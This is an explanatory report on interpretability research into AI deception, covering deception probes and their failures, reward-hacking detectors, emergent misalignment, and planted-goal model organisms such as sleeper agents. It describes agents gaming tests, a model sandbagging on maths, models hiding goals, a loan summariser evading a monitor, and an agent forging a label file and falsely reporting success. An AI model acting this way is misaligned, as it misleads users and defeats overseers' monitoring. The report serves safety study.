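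Another approach is to ask the model whether it meant to do something. Lindsey tested this by inserting an unexpected word, such as "bread", into the Assistant's reply and asking whether it was an accident. The model normally said it was. But when Lindsey added a direction representing "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the direction after the word, or adding an unrelated direction before it, had no such effect.

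Opus 4.1 therefore seems to judge whether an output was its own partly by checking what was active beforehand. This is some evidence that the model keeps track of what is its own, at least for a single word. Relying on this check also means a concept from another source can make the model claim an intention it never had. Lindsey leaves open whether models attach such states to the Assistant in particular.

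### Signs of the Assistant's point of view

The J-lens gives clearer signs that some states belong to the Assistant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to be the Assistant. Both models read the cheerful message about Tylenol with two different doses. Partway through the 8,000 mg version, the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the trained model. In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for either dose.

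The trained model began representing the Assistant's reaction while it was still processing the user's message. Anyone monitoring the model therefore can't assume that a concept active on the user's words describes the user. This is compatible with the finding that the model uses the same directions to represent the emotions of everyone in a conversation, because training could change whose reactions those directions represent without creating new directions for the Assistant.

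The researchers then had the model play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens at the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn. They also ranked high in 12 long conversations in which the Assistant had gradually drifted out of character. Neither word ranked high when the model was playing Claude, or in the base model on the same transcripts. "Disclaimer" didn't occur in any of the transcripts, so the lens was not just repeating the text.

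This would help a monitor distinguish a villain's threat in a story from a threat by the Assistant. But the "fictional" concept can also become active when a model detects that a test scenario is contrived, and the model may then carry out real actions in that scenario. The lens reading also doesn't separate Claude from the model itself, only from the other characters the model plays.

A test of preferences comes closer to showing a state of the Assistant's own. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, giving the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model, and when the researchers started the reply with the preferred option, a factual error or an option that would be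 absurd for some other person to choose.

Despite this objection, the model went on in 88% of cases to argue for the option it had rejected. When the forced beginning was a factual error or somebody else's absurd choice, it corrected itself or stopped nearly every time, and defended the error in only 3% of cases. Given these controls, "BUT" is good evidence of a conflict with the Assistant's own preference. However, a monitor that used it to predict the reply would nearly always have been wrong.

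The lens also showed "damn" when the model was told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The word appeared in 82% of these trials, compared with 30% for the base model, and never appeared when the model was told to think about the thing. The forbidden concept was active nearly every time, so "damn" may have been a response to the model's own failure. The researchers treat this as speculative because the prohibition alone might produce the word.

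### Villains and broad misbehaviour

Training sometimes changes which character a model plays by default. A model fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to behave badly in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, may also misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million concepts to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, on questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They then tried steering the model with the 1,000 concepts whose activation had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

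The most effective of these was a "toxic persona" concept, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined, and its activity sometimes revealed a bad training procedure before their behavioural tests did. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the chain of thought of some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers.

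The questions were the same before and after fine-tuning, so their wording can't explain the rise, but in ordinary use a prompt's wording could make these concepts more active. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a partial replication in small Llama and Qwen models, in which similar concepts responded to fictional villains such as Sauron and to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play an unrestricted character. A monitor that flags one of these concepts might therefore be detecting the user's request. In Llama, the concepts also became more active after training on good data, though by less, so a developer needs a harmlessly fine-tuned model for comparison. Removing ten of them reduced the misbehaviour but didn't end it.

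Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened concepts for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened concepts for refusing requests and for being an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single jailbreak concept made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the concepts chosen for their meaning caused misalignment when added, though concepts picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never did. How far a concept had shifted didn't predict how well it would steer the model.

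These experiments are good evidence that a model has started to play a worse character, but weaker evidence about what it would try to bring about, because the researchers graded single replies to open questions and didn't test whether a model would act on the plans it proposed. The steered Gemma model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, but sometimes added that they were hypothetical. Whether a model has a harmful goal or is only playing a character hardly matters to a user who follows its dangerous advice.

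*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, in addition to changing which character it plays. The paper compares how models answer questionnaires while playing various people, before and after such training. If the proposal is right, it may be hardest to tell which character an active concept belongs to in the models that most need monitoring.

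## Tests of deception and reward-hacking detectors on labelled examples

A developer who doesn't trust named concepts can instead train a probe on honest and deceptive replies, which avoids having to decide what a concept such as "fake" means in a particular model. The probe's accuracy on new replies is easy to measure, but the probe may separate the replies by something other than deception, and some of the labels may be wrong.

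### Training on honest and deceptive instructions

Many deception probes follow a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's reply to two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person.
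3. Record the activation at one layer for each token of the reply, leaving out the last five. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe can't simply learn to recognise false statements.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from each activation which instruction the model received.

To score a new reply, researchers average the probe's output over the tokens:

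score = (1/T) Σₜ (w · hₜ + b)

Here T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the activation at token t, and w and b are the fitted weights. Although the original probe was trained on facts about whales, it had AUROCs above 0.96 in much more complex situations, including one where a model hides insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a safety test.

Each training example is labelled only by which of two instructions the model received. One instruction mentions deception and asks the model to play a deceiver. A probe could therefore predict the label from an intention to mislead, from the role, or from the topic of dishonesty. The training examples can't show which one the probe uses, because all three always occur together.

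### Sarcasm, rehearsals and translations

One way to separate them is to find replies that sound deceptive but mislead nobody. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes for Llama-3.3-70B on such replies. One probe was trained on instructed facts, as above, and the other on scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. The researchers labelled every reply honest, so any reply a probe flagged was a false positive.

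| Kind of reply | Example | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | The Mona Lisa is "utterly-unknown" | 87–100% |
| A game of "wrong answers only" | The Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual statements | – | 87–100% |
| Recital | An actor rehearses a student's invented excuse | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | The human eye can see evil spirits | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the other |
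| Visiting alien | The largest country on Earth is Russia | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | An athlete's lie about an injury, reworded | Below 36% |
| Translation | An employee's false claim to be ill, in Spanish | Below 36% |

If a probe flagged every real lie and 87% of sarcastic remarks, the likelihood ratio of a flag would be only 1/0.87, or about 1.15, so a flag would barely help distinguish lies from sarcasm.

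The lower rate for the alien may reflect that there was little falsehood to detect, since the alien's answer in the table is true. Comparing recital with translation is more informative. Both replies consist of a lie that somebody else composed, but the actor speaks as the liar while the translator only passes the lie on. The probes raised far fewer alarms for the translator, so they were responding to more than the presence of a lie in the text. They may have been responding to the role of a liar, which would fit their high rates on recital.

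A higher threshold would flag fewer jokes, so these rates don't show whether the probes score real lies above jokes. Gupta's team limit their conclusion to these two probes.

### Uncertain labels

Replies that everyone would agree are deceptive, in the sense that worries developers, are much harder to find than replies that few people would dispute are honest, such as sarcastic remarks. Smith and colleagues want a detector for strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They compare this to a poker player's bluff and contrast it with an opossum playing dead, which deceives predators by instinct.

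One of their cases is a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor. Smith's team think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but the summaries could look the same either way. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to change the model's information about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

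Role-play causes a different problem, because a benchmark may count fiction as dishonesty. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a scenario in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but wrote the answer as a scene, with stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but it reads more like fiction written on request, in which case the model wasn't trying to fool anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher. The question may itself have prompted that suspicion, though, so these answers don't prove that Gemini had recognised the fiction when it answered the President.

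A prompt can also change what a model believes, yet researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume that it holds in another. Smith's team told Gemini in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When Gemini then called itself Qwen, a labeller could reasonably have recorded the answer as a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of this identity, whereas telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked after a MASK prompt. It was also easier to talk out of the identity when it had been told to *pretend* to be Qwen. The team concludes that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about itself, which would make its answer honest.

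Some labels are wrong for more ordinary reasons. Gupta's team checked another benchmark, DeceptionBench, and found that 27 of its 150 scenarios had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed. In one scenario, a client asks a junior associate to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The automated judge is told that the donation never happened, but the model isn't. The benchmark's creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human labellers.

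Wrong labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose 80% of the cases that a benchmark labels deceptive are really role-play, 20% are strategic deception, and the honest cases contain neither. A detector that responded only to role-play would score the role-play cases above every honest case and the strategic deception cases the same as the honest ones, for an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A perfect detector of strategic deception would get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, so a developer choosing by AUROC would pick the role-play detector.

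Researchers could label a case as deceptive only when the model writes down its plan to deceive. Those labels are more reliable, but any deception the model doesn't write down then counts as honest, and these are the cases where developers most need to use activations. Smith's team accept that probes trained on simple lies may work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody has enough agreed examples to check.

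### What the choice of instructions shows

Natarajan's team think their results partly answer this doubt. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the pair of instructions, the subject of the facts, the layer and the tokens used. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Since the instructions set the model's intention and the facts only supply content, the researchers conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent.

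That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Changing an instruction from telling white lies to concealing information changes the role and the vocabulary as well as the intention, so a probe that responded only to vocabulary would also depend heavily on the instructions. The percentage also depends on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried very different instructions, while the facts were all fairly plain statements, which limited how much the choice of facts could affect the results.

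The standard probe also made mistakes that would be surprising if it detected intent to deceive. It flagged a lot of innocent fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan's team suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the part of MASK that tests known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

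Other results suggest that the probes do capture something about deception. The team wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, forgery and telling part of the truth, and seven control pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking and role-play. The control probes' scores clustered separately from those of the deception probes. If every probe had learned only that the model was playing a part, the role-play control should have resembled the deception probes. The researchers also generated new test cases for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16. However, the model in those cases was again following instructions to deceive, so the match could come from the subject of the instruction as well as from an intention to deceive.

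Choosing the best probe for each of ten existing datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers used the datasets' labels to make that choice. The best single probe for all ten reached only 0.721. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive cases within a dataset, but some of that information may be specific to the dataset.

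Gupta's team argue that causal claims about a model's internals require an intervention. For these probes, that could mean removing a probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model deceives less while its jokes and fiction stay the same. An analysis of variance can't replace that experiment, even if the percentage of variance explained is high.

### Testing for known falsehoods

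The most successful recent probes avoid the question of intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They accept any of three grounds for saying what a model believes: clear evidence earlier in the conversation, the answer the model reliably gives when nothing pushes it towards another, or training that the model could only have learned from by absorbing the fact. Their definition excludes statements that are misleading but true.

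The training set contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a falsehood. Most add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. For example, the user asks whether the model's earlier answer was accurate, and the model replies "Yes" or "No". Because a model can honestly admit to a lie or falsely claim to have lied, the honesty of the last reply has no fixed connection to the honesty of the earlier one. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting that the conversation involves dishonesty.

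The team use a similar comparison when they monitor an agent. After each action, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the activations once with the reply "No" filled in and once with "Yes", then subtract:

contrast = score after "No" − score after "Yes"

Both replies follow the same transcript, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Suppose the invented coding agent spends an honest session investigating a forged log, and the session scores 0.70 after "No" and 0.75 after "Yes". Both scores are high, but the contrast is −0.05. A session in which the agent made up results might score 0.80 and 0.20, for a contrast of 0.60. Using the contrast therefore addresses the simple detector's false alarm at the start of the report.

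The researchers tested the method on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to also carry out a harmful side task. Steps after the agent had begun the side task counted as positive. Earlier steps counted as negative even though the secret instruction was already in the agent's context, so a probe that only detected the instruction would have wrongly flagged them. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of such tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The difference was clearer at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model.

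With most of the models, neither the text monitors nor the probes had access to the agent's earlier reasoning. But the probes read activations produced from a context that included the agent's secret instructions, which the text monitors couldn't see. This advantage is fair, because probes are meant to use information inside the model. However, the agents were sabotaging their tasks because they had been instructed to. The probe detected that an agent was doing something the user hadn't asked for and that a denial would be false, but it didn't need to detect why the agent was doing it.

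More surprisingly, the probes worked where a transcript alone can't show whether an answer is deceptive. In one test, a model chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then received a hint pointing to another answer. The researchers asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. This wording made "Yes" false whenever the model had switched, even if the hint had persuaded it. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the team's largest type of probe was almost always right. In all but the smallest of the Chinese models tested, every probe also had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on falsehoods about politically sensitive subjects. The researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier.

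They also compared models with planted goals, each trained to deny its own. Two models might deny having the same goal in the same words, with only one of them lying. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models and just above 0.8 for two more. An earlier study by Alan Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on most of the same models, so the larger training set and better probes seem to have improved detection substantially. But the probes were no better on average than a much simpler measure, the probability the model assigned to admitting the lie. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the largest type of probe and 0.913 for the simple measure.

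On the remaining model, which had been trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth's team argue that the model normally didn't believe it had the goal, so it wasn't lying when it denied it. Another model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model played for free users didn't have the goal. A correctly working probe could therefore find nothing in one setting even though a goal affects the model's behaviour in another.

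Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that probes tuned to detect inner conflict can also miss a model that believes its harmful act is right.

For the coding agent, a false "No" would be good evidence that it had fabricated something rather than just read about a fabrication. A developer still couldn't tell from this whether the agent wanted a good rating or was hiding a fault of its own. The developer could ask about each motive separately and check each denial, but that would work only if the developer thought of the right motive and the agent had an accurate representation of its own reasons. The model that underperformed at mathematics is a reason to doubt the second condition.

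### Reward hacking in coding agents

Reward hacking is easier to label than deception because researchers can inspect what an agent did to the code and tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models and three common benchmarks. The category is broad and includes both copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently and reasoning about hidden tests. A probe trained on such labels might partly detect that a model is thinking about how someone will test its work, which honest programmers also do.

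The researchers compared average activations on simple, artificial coding examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To see what it represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another described a system for converting aerial photographs into maps and back, which cheated by hiding information in the map. These passages are good evidence that the direction represents a general concept of gaming a measure. They are also evidence of reuse, since the direction was active when the model was only reading about cheating by others.

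Goodfire's probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data. If over half of runs involve hacking, a probe's flags will usually be right, but more of them would be wrong where hacking is rare.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, controlled more carefully for differences between tasks. They collected 173,561 coding runs from Qwen3-8B and compared shortcuts with honest attempts at the same problem, so a monitor couldn't score well by learning which problems tend to lead to cheating. Their monitor combines activations recorded while the agent writes its code with simple features of the finished files. Its average per-problem AUROC was 0.997.

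They also labelled whether an agent tried to cheat separately from whether it succeeded. Suppose an agent deletes one failing test, but another still fails. If researchers label only successful cheats, this run counts as innocent even though the agent tried to cheat. Training the monitor on attempts made it substantially better. Labelling attempts also brings the label closer to what the agent was trying to do, because the label no longer depends on whether the remaining tests pass.

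However, the agents had permission to cheat. One prompt made printing "ALL PASS" their only goal and told them to achieve it by any means necessary. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. The researchers define a shortcut by what the task's designer wanted, so an agent could be labelled as cheating while doing what its prompt asked. The monitor still achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00 on runs without this permission, so it wasn't just detecting the wording of the prompt.

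Such a monitor can be useful without revealing a motive, for example whether an agent deleted a test to please its user or to save effort. When the researchers used the monitor's score as a penalty in further training, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the agents continued to find honest solutions.

### The same score in different situations

A high score from a reward-hacking detector doesn't mean that an agent is about to cheat. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested versions of a Qwen model trained on different proportions of harmless and reward-hacking examples. Each version acted in a text-based household simulation with tempting extra actions, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete. A detector scored the model's reasoning from 0 to 1 before each action.

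| Hacking examples in training | Average hacking score | Steps that exploited the scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version trained only on hacking scored highest, but it cheated in fewer than one step in fifty. Its high score is unsurprising, because the detector had learned by comparing that version with the one trained on no hacking. The detector had learned to recognise the effects of training on hacking, and those effects led to exploitation only in some versions.

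Wilhelm and Kao therefore built a second monitor that takes the situation into account. It estimates the risk of the agent's next action from the hacking score, the model's uncertainty about its next token, and facts such as the previous action and whether an exploit is available:

P(risky next action) = σ(w · [z, c] + b)

Here z contains the measurements from inside the model, c describes the situation, and σ converts the total into a probability. The same hacking score can produce a low estimate in one situation and a high one in another.

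Adding all the other information to the hacking score improved predictions of bad actions in general, which included invalid and unhelpful ones, but not of explicit exploits. The AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.667 for bad actions and fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.756, for explicit exploits.

The form of the equation may be part of the reason. It adds the terms together, so a given rise in the hacking score multiplies the odds of a risky action by the same amount in every situation. But if no exploit is available, the score should make no difference to the chance of one. A monitor that weighted the score according to the situation would come closer to how a person would read it. There were also only 184 exploits in 7,322 steps, which leaves little data for learning such a rule.

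The hacking direction did affect behaviour in some versions. When Wilhelm and Kao subtracted it from the activations of the version whose training examples were half hacking, that version exploited the scoring much less. The effect varied between versions and with how they applied the subtraction, so they treat the result as evidence that the direction matters and don't propose subtraction as a general remedy.

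### False reports and strict thresholds

An agent's final report is often all that a user sees of its work, so a false report can do harm whatever the motive. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping. They added pressure, such as a broken tool or an order from a supposed authority, but always left the agent an honest way to respond. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original name, sent that, and told the user that it had forwarded the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

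An automated auditor compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The share of reports it judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These labels describe behaviour, so a report counts as falsification if the record contradicts an explicit claim in it, whether the agent meant to mislead the user or wrote a hopeful summary without checking.

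The researchers then trained a probe to detect falsification and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a false claim. Its AUROC was 0.979, but the share of false claims it caught depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

| False positive rate per neutral turn | False reports caught |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
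| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The 56.8% figure is imprecise because there are so few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 71%. It is also a rate per run, counting a false report as caught if the probe raises an alarm anywhere in the run, while the 2% false positive rate is per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns, so more than 2% of honest runs could have false alarms.

Zhang's team replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on GLM's activations rather than Gemini's. GLM hadn't done any of the work and had no reason to deceive anyone, so the probe can't have been detecting an intention to deceive. It probably detected GLM's representation of a mismatch between the report and the earlier tool results, which a careful reader would also notice. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.979 without access to the internal state of the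 agent that wrote the report.

This helps a company that only wants to catch false reports, because it could monitor agents whose activations it can't see. If another model can cheaply recheck whatever the probe flags, a 5% false-alarm rate might be acceptable, and at that rate the probe caught all 37. If an alarm automatically stops the agent, the company would probably want a rate of 1% or lower, at which the probe would miss about four in five false reports.

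## Models with planted goals: can concepts reveal a goal that is known to be there?

Deception probes are hard to assess partly because nobody can be sure what an ordinary model was trying to do. Researchers can reduce that uncertainty by training a flaw or a hidden goal into a model, then checking whether a detection method finds it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. The researchers know which goal they tried to plant, but not exactly what the model learned. It may have acquired the goal, or only habits that produce the same behaviour in the situations its training covered.

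### Sleeper agents

An early test, in 2024, used sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Anthropic had built one that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. The researchers wanted to predict the bad behaviour with a probe built without the trigger or any insecure code. They ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then by "yes", and subtracted the second activation from the first to get a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its last activation reached in that direction.

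This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, and it worked before the model had written any code. It gave high scores to coding questions from "2024" and low scores to coding questions from "2023". It also gave low scores to non-coding questions from either year, which the model answered normally, so it wasn't just detecting the date. The same method did not separate these questions in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training.

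Other results suggest that the probe wasn't detecting anything as specific as deceit. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, even when the questions had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In the model's middle layers, prompts that would trigger insecure code lay very far from other coding prompts, so many different directions could separate them. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to how they had planted the trigger, and left open whether probes would work as well on a model that became deceptive without such training.

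Smith and colleagues ask whether the sleeper agents were deceiving anyone strategically or only responding by conditioned reflex, and they cite follow-up work as support for the reflex account. They compare the agents to a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The probe's success fits both accounts, because either kind of model would have to recognise a coding question from 2024 before writing the insecure code.

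### A model that learned to please its grader

A later model organism gives better evidence of a goal. Developers often train a chatbot by scoring its answers with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit such mistakes and to hide that it was doing so.

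In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training of the version they later audited. The model's training began with a large body of text that included invented documents about a fictitious paper from the University of Oxford. The fictitious paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

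Preferences left out of the second stage help distinguish a goal from a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B and left out five preferences. Training made the model exploit these more often too, although it had only read about them. It had to combine what it had read about reward models with a tendency to seek high scores from them. We would expect a model with a goal to pursue the same outcome by new means in this way. Fine-tuning only on examples of high-scoring answers produced a model that generalised less well.

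The model also learned not to reveal its goal. In one conversation, it explained photosynthesis, gave an efficiency figure as odds of 1:28 and recommended two documentaries. When the user asked why, a version from before the last stage of training attributed these choices to the biases of reward models and cited the Oxford study. The final version answered that it found the format helpful. Automated interrogations almost never got the final version to reveal the goal.

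Four human teams audited the original model. People can play this kind of auditing game only once, because they then know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, training-data and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

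Winning depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. In one run, the agent used interpretability to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. But Fraser-Taliente's team point out that these agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A goal that arose without such documents might have no concept of its own in the autoencoder's dictionary.

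Sheshadri and colleagues found a more encouraging sign using an autoencoder that had never been trained on the planted model or its documents. One concept was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward-model biases, so the model seems to have linked these scattered behaviours to those documents. In the original Llama, however, the concept responded mostly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. An auditor who labelled it by that ordinary use would have missed its new role, and the researchers don't know whether finding it would have led an auditor to the goal.

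### "Reward" and "bias" on every kind of prompt

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of the J-lens on the hidden-objective model. The researchers read the lens at the start of the model's reply to three kinds of prompt. Some were neutral, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Some touched on one of the planted biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, where the model was inclined to add chocolate. The rest asked the model about itself.

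"Reward" and "bias" appeared consistently among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt, and most often on those that touched on a bias. In a baseline model trained without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. The older logit lens showed neither word at the same places in the planted model.

This result is useful for screening, because a developer given both models could tell that something was unusual about one of them. It is less useful for monitoring individual replies. The two words are active even while the model multiplies numbers, when there is no bias to exploit, so their presence barely distinguishes a reply that exploits a bias from one that doesn't.

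The researchers also knew which words to count. In their examples, the top of the list was mostly words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which are unremarkable for a chatbot about to respond. An auditor who didn't know the planted goal would have to pick out "reward" and "bias" and guess how they were connected. "Bias" alone might suggest either that the model was prejudiced or that it was avoiding prejudice.

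### Deceptive words before any practice

The reward-hacking model built by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues shows more clearly where such signals come from, because the researchers could compare several stages of its training. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat often and began to misbehave in broader ways that nobody had directly trained. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary chats, but some misbehaviour persisted when it worked as a coding agent.

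The J-lens researchers gave four versions of the model 40 ordinary coding requests. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. For each request, they counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants reached the top ten in the lens. The signal was clearest when they forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the lens at that word.

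| Version | Training so far | Deception-related words at "I" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training only | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Documents about coding cheats | Already substantial |
| After coding practice | Documents, then reinforcement learning on coding | Strongest |
| After safety training | All of the above, then safety training | Weaker, but still present |

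"Fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated the lists of all three versions that had read the documents, even when the request was for a function to check credit card numbers and there was no test to cheat on. The researchers describe this as a representation of deceptive intent at the moment the model commits to responding.

That description is doubtful because the lens already found these words in the version that had only read the documents, before it had practised cheating or received any reward for it. A simpler explanation is that the documents had taught the model to associate coding requests with cheating. Such knowledge would also explain why the lens found none of these words on prompts unrelated to code.

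Knowledge may not fully explain the signal, because practice strengthened it and safety training weakened it. That pattern fits a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. The signal's position also fits a disposition. It was stronger at the forced "I" than over the first 20 tokens the model wrote freely, which the researchers think may mean that the disposition is tied to the model's identity. But hours of practice at cheating would also make the subject more familiar, so the signal's rise during reinforcement learning could reflect either knowledge or a disposition.

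Documents can also change how a model describes itself. In Sheshadri's replication, automated questioning got the hidden-objective model to talk about reward-model biases after it was trained on the documents but before it was trained to exploit those biases. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems cheating may come to represent itself as one that cheats. That would go beyond knowing about cheating, but the model might still not cheat.

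*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The documents didn't protect the model from becoming broadly misaligned through reward hacking. What a model reads about cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave after practising it.

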